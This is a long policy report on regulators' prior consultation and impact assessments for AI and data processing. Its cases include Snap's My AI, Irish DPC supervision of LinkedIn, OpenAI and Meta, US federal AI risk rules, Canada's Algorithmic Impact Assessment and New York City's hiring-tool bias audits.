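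Later evidence on national authorities is mostly descriptive. Officials FRA interviewed in 2022 and 2023 said they received "very few" requests, but FRA was collecting experiences and did not count the requests. In December 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, sent the Commission its evidence on how the GDPR was working (EDPB 2023). The enforcement chapter has headings for complaints, investigations, corrective measures and court challenges, but none for prior consultation.

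In 2025 the EDPS issued eight opinions after consultations by Europol, the EU's police agency, which withdrew one further request. Several of these concerned AI. Europol wanted to develop machine-learning models to sort the huge quantities of data that police take from seized devices, and the EDPS examined both the development of the models and their later use. When consulted on a plan to search the EU's new border database, the EDPS recommended that people meaningfully review any matches.

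Prior consultation can lead an organisation to update its impact assessment before deployment. Europol, for example, consulted on a proposed tool that would find faces in images and videos and automatically blur those of children. It was unclear which legal rules applied to adapting the model with openly available data. Europol paused the consultation and decided to return later with an updated impact assessment.

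Consultation can also continue as a system grows. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, runs a database of evidence of war crimes and similar offences. The EDPS had already given four opinions on the database when Eurojust consulted it again in 2025 about sharing data with more people and adding a tool that turns scanned pages into searchable text. A developer of AI models that change every few months would need similar repeated consultation, since advice on one version may be of little use for the next.

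The trigger for consultation is different for Europol than for a private company. Article 90 of the 2018 regulation, which covers police data, also requires consultation where the type of processing involves a high risk, for instance because it uses new technology. An agency can't avoid consultation under that condition just by recording that its safeguards are good. The trigger may not be the main reason for the higher number of consultations, because Europol's work is also unusually sensitive and it deals constantly with one specialised supervisor. Still, the example makes it harder to argue that prior consultation is unworkable for AI.

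### Why there are so few requests

The most favourable explanation for why organisations seldom consult is that they nearly always reduce their risks to an acceptable level. The EDPS tested something close to this in 2024, after noticing how rarely EU institutions consulted it about administrative matters such as staff records. It asked 72 institutions for their latest DPIAs in cases where they had decided not to consult. Several said that they had never consulted because their safeguards had always reduced the risk enough (García Sánchez, 2024, *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*).

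The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) received 79 data protection impact assessments, and 37 of them did not adequately assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms. Some institutions had assessed only information security risks, such as a break-in, and not how the system would affect people when it worked as planned. An institution that hasn't properly assessed the original risk can't know that the remaining risk is acceptable. These flaws undermine the institutions' assurance that everything was under control, though they don't prove that any of the 37 plans was dangerous. The EDPS did not report how many of the plans it would have expected institutions to submit for consultation.

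In its guidance, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) told institutions that it expected few consultations because the law makes controllers responsible for their own compliance. According to García Sánchez, it still expected "definitely more" than it received. Two institutions said they had not consulted the EDPS because they had relied on another institution's data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and others had contacted it informally instead. Informal contact may be quicker and more useful, but it lacks the deadlines and fixed list of documents that apply to formal consultation.

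FRA's interviewees attributed the low number of requests mainly to ignorance. They thought that many controllers know in general that data protection risks exist but don't understand what those risks involve or how to prevent them, and they found this especially striking in the development of AI systems. That is plausible, particularly for small companies. However, the interviewees inferred it partly from the low number of requests, which would be just as likely if controllers were reducing the risks enough not to need consultation.

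Unfamiliarity with DPIAs is probably not the main reason consultations are rare. The EU institutions are a useful check on this because they ought to know the law, and the EDPS found no structural problem in how they recognised risks when deciding whether they needed a DPIA. They had produced 242 DPIAs since 2018, up from 17 at the time of the EDPS's previous survey in 2020. Consultations were still scarce, which was one of the EDPS's reasons for running the new survey.

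Osiej and Czarnecki put more weight on fear of fines, at least in Poland, where in their experience managers hesitated to approach an authority that seemed increasingly willing to impose them. They noted that Finland had many requests and few fines, while Germany had few requests and many fines. But Germany is a much larger country, and per head, Finland's authority had imposed nearly three times as many fines as Germany's. Iceland's had imposed even more per head, yet Finland and Iceland both had high rates of consultation. Osiej and Czarnecki thought they had too little data to establish cause and effect.

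Fear may still deter some controllers from consulting. FRA's interviewees described public bodies that launched data projects without consulting because they feared or distrusted the authority. Such fear is probably more justified than Osiej and Czarnecki suggest. They argue that a controller consults before it has done anything wrong, and that an opinion from the authority practically removes the danger of a later finding against it. But an opinion covers only the plan that the controller described, and Article 36 contains no safe harbour. A controller that consults also gives the regulator a document in which it admits to a high risk, and the regulator may respond with a ban.

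Formal defects account for some of the Polish result. Applicants in Poland must satisfy the general code of administrative procedure as well as Article 36. The authority rejected its first request, from October 2018, because of a faulty power of attorney and missing information. Correct paperwork would have prevented that rejection, but the authority received so few requests that Poland would have had far fewer consultations than Finland even if it had accepted them all.

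The cost of waiting probably matters more for a commercial launch. Suppose the insurer has an annual turnover of €500 million and expects the new premiums to earn it €1 million a week. An eight-week delay would cost it €8 million, while the maximum fine for failing to consult is €10 million. On money alone, it would consult only if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 80 percent. The insurer could reduce the cost by submitting its plan while engineers were still building the system. And if the system turned out to be unlawful, the insurer could lose far more than the fine for not consulting. But a company that wants to launch quickly still has a reason to judge its safeguards generously, and if its own DPIA gives a score of 6, it is difficult for anyone to show that it should have consulted.

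The self-assessed trigger therefore seems to be the most important part of the explanation. It doesn't exclude the others, because a manager who fears the regulator or doesn't understand the risk can also avoid the procedure by recording a low score. The trigger can't explain why Finland and Germany differ so much under the same law. Local habits, how helpful the authority is and how it counts requests may all contribute, but nobody seems to have separated their effects.

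### Proposed changes to the rules

Each national authority currently draws up its own list of uses that need a DPIA. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing this in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB would develop common lists of uses that do and don't need a DPIA, together with a common template and method. The EDPB and the EDPS welcomed this but wanted the EDPB to control the result, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*.

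If a common list exempted a use from a DPIA, that use would normally never reach the regulator, because the duty to consult under Article 36 depends on the DPIA's findings. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warns that wider exemptions could weaken prior consultation and leave more of the judgement about risk to the organisations processing the data. The danger depends on what the list contains. Exempting a small firm's payroll would not weaken oversight, but an exemption for "customer service chatbots" could cover systems that nobody foresaw when the list was written.

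The EDPB has also published a draft DPIA template, which controllers would be free to ignore. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* describes how it would work. The controller links each risk to specific safeguards and states whether they are already in place or only planned. It then reassesses the remaining risk and records whether it approves the plan, approves it with conditions, rejects it or refers it to the authority under Article 36. The insurer in the example would still make the decision itself, but if it used the template, it would have to record that its staff reviews had reduced the score from 12 to 6, and an inspector could later ask for the evidence.

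None of the Omnibus's changes to the GDPR is law yet. A draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would amend fourteen of the GDPR's articles. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They still have to negotiate the final text with the Parliament, as White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

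## How have AI companies dealt with data protection regulators around a launch?

Organisations rarely use the formal consultation procedure, but AI companies often talk to data protection regulators. Some of these conversations start months before a launch and change the product, while others start too late or only after the regulator has used its legal powers. The fullest public record concerns My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to its messaging app Snapchat in 2023, because the British regulator had to decide whether Snap should have consulted it.

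### Snap's My AI

Snap's chatbot, My AI, answers users' questions with a language model from OpenAI. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It dated its first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) 24 February, released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February, and extended it to all UK users on 19 April.

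Between 1 March and 18 April, more than a third of My AI's daily users were aged 13 to 17. In the DPIA, Snap wrote that the chatbot's risks were "compounded" for this age group. It rated the likelihood of harm as "probable", the severity as "significant" and the overall risk as "high". In a later section on safeguards, it marked the residual risk as "high" too and recorded that it had "accepted" this risk. Snap repeated these entries in three more versions, dated 13 April, 19 May and 26 May. As the ICO interprets Article 36, a company that finds a high residual risk must consult the regulator before it starts processing data, but Snap had not done so.

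Snap contacted the ICO, though not under Article 36. On 17 March it asked for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda. They met on 20 April, the day after the full release. When the ICO then asked informally for the DPIA, Snap replied that it was a "live document" and that it was "not minded to share it at this stage". It offered instead to answer eight general questions the ICO had published for AI developers. On 19 May the ICO issued an information notice, a binding demand for documents. Snap sent the fourth version of the DPIA a week later, then redacted copies of the other three, and unredacted copies of all four on 5 June.

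The ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October. It provisionally found that the DPIAs were inadequate and that Snap should have consulted it. It proposed to make Snap stop using British users' data for My AI until the company produced an assessment that complied with the law.

Snap answered that "high" had been a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that staff had concluded in a series of meetings from 22 to 24 February that the safeguards reduced the risk to children to "medium". According to the statement, somebody recorded this conclusion wrongly in the first DPIA, and nobody noticed as the error passed into later versions.

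The ICO noted inconsistencies in what Snap had told it, and that a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous" had apparently let the same important error through four times. But it accepted Snap's explanation, and on 21 May 2024 it decided that Snap had not breached the duty to consult. It also found that a fifth DPIA, submitted on 22 November 2023, satisfied Article 35, so it had no grounds for an enforcement notice.

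### The difference between "high" and "medium"

The ICO decided that Snap had rated the risk to teenagers as medium in February 2023, but it did not find that this rating was correct. Because the duty to consult depends on the company's own score, the regulator has to establish what the company concluded, and most of the evidence for that will come from the company.

The dispute over the wording of Article 36 also mattered here. In all four DPIAs, Snap rated the overall risk to teenagers "high" before considering safeguards, and its witness spoke of high risks that the company had since mitigated. On the literal reading, the duty to consult depends on the risk without safeguards, so Snap would probably have had to consult even if "high" was the wrong word for the risk that remained after them.

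The ICO reproduced the "high" and "accepted" entries in its decision to show why it had opened an investigation. If Snap had written "medium" in February, with the same chatbot and the same thin analysis, the ICO could still have criticised the DPIA, but it would have had little basis for alleging a failure to consult. Other companies might conclude that it is safer to record a lower risk. In *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, Boardman, a data protection lawyer, sensibly suggests an automatic check on any DPIA that records an unmitigated high risk, in case somebody has made an error. However, that check would miss a "medium" that should have been "high".

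The ICO's pressure did, however, produce a much better assessment. In the fifth DPIA, Snap described step by step which data it used for what purpose, how long it kept each category, and what it passed to OpenAI and to Microsoft, its advertising partner. It gave the number of users and how many were teenagers. It considered risks such as lonely teenagers relying on the chatbot for emotional support, and set out safeguards specific to that age group, including content filters and parental controls. It also discussed measures it had rejected.

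At least one change affected the product itself. During the roll-out, Snap had removed a notice telling users that the technology was new and that they should not give it confidential or sensitive information. Boardman reports that the revised DPIA recorded that the notice had been restored. Restoring it may have helped a 14-year-old user more than the DPIA's extra analysis did.

The improvement came late, though. Snap completed the fifth DPIA almost nine months after subscribers got My AI, and the ICO took another six months to close the case. If Snap had submitted its first DPIA for formal consultation on 24 February, the eight weeks would have ended on 21 April, two days after it actually released the chatbot to everyone. With the six-week extension, the consultation would have ended on 2 June. The ICO thought the early DPIAs were poor enough that it might well have paused the deadline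 to ask for more information. Even so, it would have questioned Snap before most British teenagers had access, and Snap would have given up little more than its subscriber trial if the consultation had taken eight weeks.

### Informal consultation in Ireland

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead regulator under the GDPR. The DPC discusses planned products with these companies in a process it calls supervision. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this process as voluntary and distinct from formal inquiries, and compares it to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop a product under a regulator's oversight. The aim is to influence the design before the company starts using personal data. A company doesn't have to declare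 a high residual risk to take part, so the DPC can discuss products that would never reach it under Article 36.

In March 2025, LinkedIn told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it intended to train its generative AI models on the personal data of its members in the EU from early November. According to its annual report for 2025, the DPC was concerned about what LinkedIn was telling its members, how much data it would use, how it would treat sensitive data, and whether data about under-18s would be included. LinkedIn reduced the kinds of data it would use and shortened the period they would come from. It also improved its measures for excluding under-18s, added filters to avoid sensitive material such as trade union content, and rewrote its notices to make clear that members could opt out.

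The DPC stressed that it had "not approved or found compliant" LinkedIn's training. It said only that the changes made further intervention unnecessary "at present", and required LinkedIn to report within five months of starting on how well the safeguards were working. LinkedIn therefore gained some reassurance but no legal protection. The DPC could still open an inquiry if the filters let trade union posts through.

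The DPC examined the technology more closely in its contact with OpenAI. In February 2025 the company told the DPC about ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flight prices or book a restaurant table on a user's behalf. The DPC reviewed the DPIA and then asked for a demonstration of the system behind the user's screen, to see the safeguards OpenAI had described. OpenAI launched the agent in the EU in July. The changes the DPC lists as examples all concern what OpenAI tells users. One is a notice about the importance of monitoring an agent with so much authority to act for them.

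Changes of this kind seem to be common. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72 percent of supervision outcomes involved transparency. Privacy regulators have clear legal rules for notices, and companies can rewrite notices quickly. But a better notice does not make the agent less likely to book the wrong flight.

The DPC had 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, including 498 in multinational technology. It classed 352 of those 498 as directly related to technology companies. The rest may include exchanges with other European regulators, which are also part of this work. Companies approached the DPC in 152 of the 352 cases (43 percent), and the DPC approached the company in the other 200.

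Those 200 contacts matter because they didn't depend on a company's willingness to come forward. A regulator that hears of a planned chatbot can ask about it even if the company has scored every risk as "medium". But the regulator has to hear of the plan first, and the figures don't show how many of the contacts took place before a launch or how many concerned AI. One product may also account for several contacts.

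The number of products is a better guide to the reach of informal consultation. The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Apple, DeepSeek, Microsoft and TikTok, and most of these engagements ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission (2026)). That averages 36 a year. In Osiej and Czarnecki's 2020 comparison of eight countries, only Finland had received more than 36 formal requests in total, for technology of any kind. The DPC's work is also shifting towards newer systems. A deputy commissioner estimated that AI made up a quarter of the DPC's contact with companies and other controllers, and that generative AI accounted for 79 percent of that quarter (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

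### Objections close to a launch

Google left little time to discuss its first chatbot, Bard, with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). In June 2023 it was about to launch Bard in the EU, about three months after launching it in the US and Britain. The DPC said it had received neither a detailed briefing nor a data protection impact assessment, and Google postponed the launch by about a month without a formal order. Bard launched in the EU on 13 July with clearer information and more controls for users, and Google agreed to give the DPC a report after three months.

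Meta waited much longer. In June 2024, at the DPC's request, it paused a plan to train its language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. It did not send the DPC updated documents until February 2025. During the discussions, Meta gave users longer notice, made its objection form easier to use and available in the apps, and improved its data filtering. The DPC again withheld approval. It required Meta to report on the safeguards after completing a training run with European data, and the report was still pending at the end of 2025.

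The timing mattered more for Meta's users than for Bard's. Google could add a control to its chatbot at any time, but a developer can't easily remove one person's posts from a model already trained on them. An objection form is therefore most useful before training begins.

The DPC had less success persuading X, which was using Europeans' public posts to develop its Grok chatbot. Newsday reports that X agreed to stop permanently in September 2024, but only after the DPC applied urgently to the Irish High Court in August. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to develop the Grok models, and was still gathering information at the end of the year.

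Informal consultation probably works as well as it does because companies know about these powers. Google and Meta agreed to wait without a court order, but each could guess that the regulator might use its powers if the company refused. Similarly, Snap withheld its DPIA when the ICO requested it informally, then produced it when the ICO made a binding request. A testing body without such powers, like those in the United States and Britain, would have fewer options if a developer refused.

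### The formal inquiry into PaLM 2

In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) opened an inquiry into PaLM 2, one of Google's large language models. The inquiry concerns whether Google complied with any duty to carry out a DPIA before using Europeans' personal data to develop the model. Google said it would work constructively with the regulator.

The inquiry is fairly narrow, since the DPC has to decide whether the law required an assessment and, if so, whether Google made one in time. Yet the DPC appears to have published no decision by early December 2026, more than two years after opening the inquiry, and its annual report does not list PaLM 2 among the cross-border inquiries that reached a key stage in 2025. The inquiry also started late, when Google's products were already running on PaLM 2's successor, Gemini (Fortune, 2024). A decision could still clarify for other developers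 when they must assess the training of a general-purpose model, but it can no longer influence how Google trained or launched PaLM 2.

Other formal cases have taken longer. The DPC began investigating Google's use of location data in 2020 and announced a €403 million fine in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026). Companies do not have to pay a fine until a court confirms it. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the DPC's fines total about €4.5 billion, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, or less than 0.5%.

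### What informal contact gains and loses

Informal contact is much faster than a formal inquiry. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on 4 December, concerns AI agents that users connect to their email or direct messages. Several companies had planned to train models on the private messages these agents extract. The DPC objected, and after what it described as recent weeks of engagement, the companies committed not to do so. An inquiry as long as the one in the location case would have ended long after the training did.

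It is less clear that informal contact is faster than formal prior consultation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in the EU about five months after first telling the DPC about it. Etsy's customer service chatbot, a simple system that answers common questions from a fixed set of help articles, took about six months from first contact to launch, and the DPC made its recommendations after about three. The formal procedure takes at most 14 weeks unless the regulator pauses it. However, the companies' intervals include their own development time. LinkedIn had always planned to start in November, so its eight months of discussion may not have delayed it. Informal contact saves a company time mainly because it can begin while the product is unfinished and the company has no complete DPIA to submit.

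The lack of a deadline can hurt companies or users. Meta had no date by which the DPC had to answer, and users had no guarantee that discussions would end before a launch. Snap, for example, asked to meet the ICO about My AI a month before the full release, but the two first discussed it when the chatbot was already available to every British user. Under a standstill rule, Snap would have had to wait before releasing it that widely.

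The public also learns less. The DPC did not name the companies that had planned to train on private messages. Someone who emails a friend may not know that the friend uses an AI agent, let alone whether one of those companies makes it. Journalists can't easily find out, because Irish law exempts the DPC's regulatory files from freedom of information requests. Formal consultation doesn't guarantee publicity either. The contested case against Snap, by contrast, led to a detailed public decision that other companies can use to learn what a good DPIA contains.

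Confidentiality may make a company franker about an unfinished product, because its competitors won't read about it. The DPC's annual report also offsets some of the secrecy by naming LinkedIn, OpenAI and others and summarising what they changed. But the DPC chooses which cases to describe, and readers see only its summary of the discussion.

Without published decisions, it is hard to tell whether a regulator treats similar companies alike. LinkedIn and Meta both planned to train models on their users' data, and both had to improve their notices and filters. LinkedIn's report was due within five months of the start of its training, while Meta's was due when a training run was complete. Outsiders can't check whether there is a good reason for the difference. General statements help because they also warn companies that took no part in the talks, as the DPC did when it declared that training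 on private communications breaks the GDPR.

A voluntary process can also put cooperative companies at a disadvantage. Meta paused its European training plans in June 2024 because the DPC asked it to, and they stayed on hold for at least eight months. X was still using Europeans' posts to train AI in August, when the DPC went to court.

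## Do organisations carry out impact assessments, and do they change anything?

A regulator consulted before a launch works mostly from the organisation's own impact assessment, so consultation can't achieve much if that assessment is missing or poor. Suppose a city buys software to rank applicants for public housing. It may never write an assessment, or it may copy one from the seller's brochure. It may also write a careful one, find that the software ranks disabled applicants too low, and use it anyway. Compliance figures usually show only whether an assessment exists.

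### Are the assessments done?

The share of required data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) that European organisations complete is hard to estimate, because nobody keeps a list of the uses that need one. The regulators FRA interviewed thought the number was low, but this was only an impression.

In 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) produced a firmer figure for one industry when it reviewed supermarkets and convenience stores, including market leaders with a combined 66.8% of the grocery market. These companies had carried out 215 DPIAs in three years, or about 72 a year. They had much to assess, because the industry was adopting body-worn cameras, live video displays at self-service checkouts and AI that analyses images in shops and supply chains. The figure shows that large retailers know about the duty and carry out DPIAs, but the DPC did not estimate how many they should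 have done.

The question is easier to study in Canada because federal departments must publish their assessments. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, covers systems that make or help to make administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a visa. Before using such a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk questions cover the project, the algorithm, the data, the kind of decision and its likely effects. Each answer is worth points, and the system is placed in one of four levels based on its total as a percentage of the maximum.

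| Level | Score | Expected effects | Expert review | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief | None | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | At least one | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | At least one | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | At least two | A human |

Higher levels also bring stricter duties to notify people and explain decisions to them. Under the directive as first issued, any Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, so the answers to a questionnaire could trigger a requirement similar to licensing.

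In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of about 300 automated tools that Canadian public bodies, nearly all of them federal, had used. The government had published fewer than 20 assessments by then. The real gap is smaller than the difference between these numbers, because many of the tools don't help decide anything about an individual, and the directive exempts systems departments acquired before April 2020. But there is no reliable list of the systems the directive covers, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing assessment is lawful.

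The United States has tried to solve this by making agencies list their uses of AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deployment, an agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, potential effects and costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies must also monitor the system after deployment, train its operators and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a human.

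Unlike the GDPR, the memorandum requires an agency to switch off a high-impact system that doesn't comply. Agencies had 365 days to prepare, until 3 April 2026. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table shows some of the results.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on all 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
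| Labor | Reported that its one high-impact use complied, and that it had paused or ended uses below the standard |
| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed the independent review as unfinished |
| State | Listed no appeal process for either of its two high-impact uses; retired a third |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its remaining one did not yet meet every requirement |
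| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Did not reply or publish an updated list |

The missing departments include some with the most sensitive uses of AI. Homeland Security, for example, uses the app Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs its agents take in the field. A partial government shutdown had restricted the department's work for more than 50 days. But agencies had known about similar requirements since the Biden administration issued an earlier version in March 2024.

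Agencies can also avoid the practices lawfully. They may skip them for a small, short pilot that the agency's chief AI officer has certified. That officer may also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. Agencies seem to have issued few waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, which had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed that tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

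Reclassifying a system takes less effort than using a waiver. An agency must recertify a waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. To decide that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes isn't high-impact, an official only has to write to the agency's own AI chief. The agency should publish a summary of the decision, but OMB receives the decision itself only if it asks. Some reclassifications look reasonable, such as the two at the Energy Department, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and in September 2026 its inspector general called for better classification of them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

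The list can also be incomplete. The tax agency, the IRS, had 61 entries in an inventory covered by FedScoop. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the IRS had left out some of its uses of AI (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By September a further report put the agency's uses in the hundreds and found that it had not yet assessed the risks of some of them (described in Cohn, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, 2026). Part of the increase may be real growth, but officials can't ask for an assessment of a system they don't know about.

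### What a missing assessment proves

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how hard it can be to prove that an organisation has skipped an assessment. Since July 2023 the law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent "bias audit" every year, publish it, and tell applicants about the tool. The audit is narrower than a full impact assessment because it measures only how the tool treats people of different sexes and races.

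Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law by having students look for audits as a job seeker would. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list based largely on firms that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the employers' websites and their pages on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what the students found and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

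Employers in the sample had published 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, while others may have sent notices by email or put the audit somewhere the students didn't look. The biggest difficulty is that the law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. City rules define this narrowly: the employer must rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions.

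Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. If both reject 80% of applicants after looking at the same score, the law would cover an employer that gives the score 60% of the weight, but not one that gives 40% each to the score and the CV and 20% to a cover letter. Outsiders can't see these weights, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

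Federal hiring has a similar loophole. OMB presumes that AI used as a principal basis for employment decisions, including screening, is high-impact, and says a use can qualify even if a human oversees the decision. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI for evaluating applicants usually isn't high-impact. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the evidence and adopts the AI's work supplies a separate justification for the decision. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without making the decision.

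OPM's reasoning is sound if the official starts from the evidence, though an official with 400 applications and one afternoon will probably start from the AI's summaries. Testing and an impact assessment would help to show where the official starts, but OPM's advice lets the agency skip both by assuming that the review is independent.

### Are the assessments any good?

The best evidence on the quality of DPIAs is still the European Data Protection Supervisor's survey of EU institutions, in which nearly half the assessments dealt inadequately with risks to people's rights. There is little reason to expect better from an average company. The Irish supermarket review adds less, because the DPC published no verdict on the 215 DPIAs. The DPC found and helped to correct several failings, but the examples it gave concerned other documents, such as one company's record of data uses, which was based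 on a British template and did not properly reflect its Irish operations.

Canada's scoring makes assessments easier to compare, but a department can still influence the result. A system that scores 55% for risk belongs in Level III, but if the department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the questionnaire takes 15% off the risk score. The system then falls to Level II and no longer needs a human to make the final decision. This rewards departments for adding safeguards, as intended, but an official who answers a few questions generously can get the same reduction, and a reader who sees only the published answers may not notice.

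New York's audits give the clearest view of quality because they contain numbers. The main one is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 divided by 0.5, or 0.9. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't forbid tools that fall below 0.8.

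In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. There were 116, in 44 reports, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. But the ratios may be a poor guide to how the tools treat people, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants.

To see how much this matters, let *s* be the number of people selected from a group, *n* the number of applicants known to belong to it, and *x* the number whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, its true selection rate would lie between

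s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose that 50 more people had applied in the example without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45/150, or 0.3, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, on the least favourable assumption, 70% of the ratios for which they had the necessary figures could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

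Some audits had worse problems, though many of these were lawful. The law allows auditors to use test data when there is too little real data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Those scores can't be used to measure bias in the actual tool. Employers may also rely on data pooled from several companies, so the audit on an employer's website may contain little or no information about its own applicants.

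The public audits may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 ratios in Wright and colleagues' smaller sample were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed its audit from its website before their study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool.

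### Do assessments change the system?

There is little evidence that assessments have led organisations to redesign or cancel systems, partly because a successful assessment may leave no public trace. If an engineer notices in an early draft that a camera would record the staff changing room, and moves the camera, nobody outside the company will hear about it. Some of the 215 supermarket DPIAs may have led to changes like this, but the DPC reported only the number of DPIAs.

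The federal deadline produced the most visible withdrawals. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or returned them to development, the State Department retired one, and Labor and NASA reported dropping uses that fell short. The threat of a compulsory shutdown probably contributed to these changes. But the agencies didn't explain whether testing had revealed a danger or a team had decided that an unimportant tool wasn't worth the paperwork. The inventory would not distinguish a tool dropped after a damning assessment from a good one dropped over a missing form.

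Some New York employers also avoided automated hiring tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Others avoided them altogether even though the city wasn't enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). These employers were reacting to the duty to assess, not to anything an assessment had found. Their decisions may not have helped applicants, because no law requires employers to measure the bias of the human recruiters who do the work instead.

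Evidence that audited tools became fairer would be more persuasive. Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. Even then, most audits gave no version number or other detail showing whether the tool had changed, so a better ratio in 2024 could come from a redesigned tool or just from different applicants.

A regulator was involved in both of the clearer DPIA examples, Snap's restored chatbot warning and Europol's postponed face-blurring tool, so it is difficult to separate the effect of writing the assessment from the effect of an official reading it. None of this evidence compares similar systems with and without an assessment, which a reliable estimate would need.

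### Paperwork and enforcement

Critics argue that impact assessments become paperwork that costs money and lets an organisation appear responsible without changing its plans. The New York audits partly support this criticism. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

Defenders reply that assessments work if organisations must publish them, outsiders review them and regulators enforce the duty. New York required employers to publish audits, but with little outside review or enforcement. The students who searched for the audits clicked through 19 pages on average and often ran out of time. Employers put the audits in website footers, drop-down menus and lists of unrelated legal notices, and some replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Job applicants are unlikely to search this hard before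 each application.

Having to publish audits can also give employers a reason to hide bad results. Suppose an employer's audit gives a ratio of 0.7, and its lawyer thinks publishing it would raise the chance of losing a $10 million discrimination case by ten percentage points, an expected cost of $1 million. Wright and colleagues put the largest fine for hiding the audit at $547,500 a year, so the employer would save money by hiding it for a year even if it had to pay the full fine. A safe harbour for employers that publish would reduce this problem, though it could also protect an employer that knowingly kept using a biased tool.

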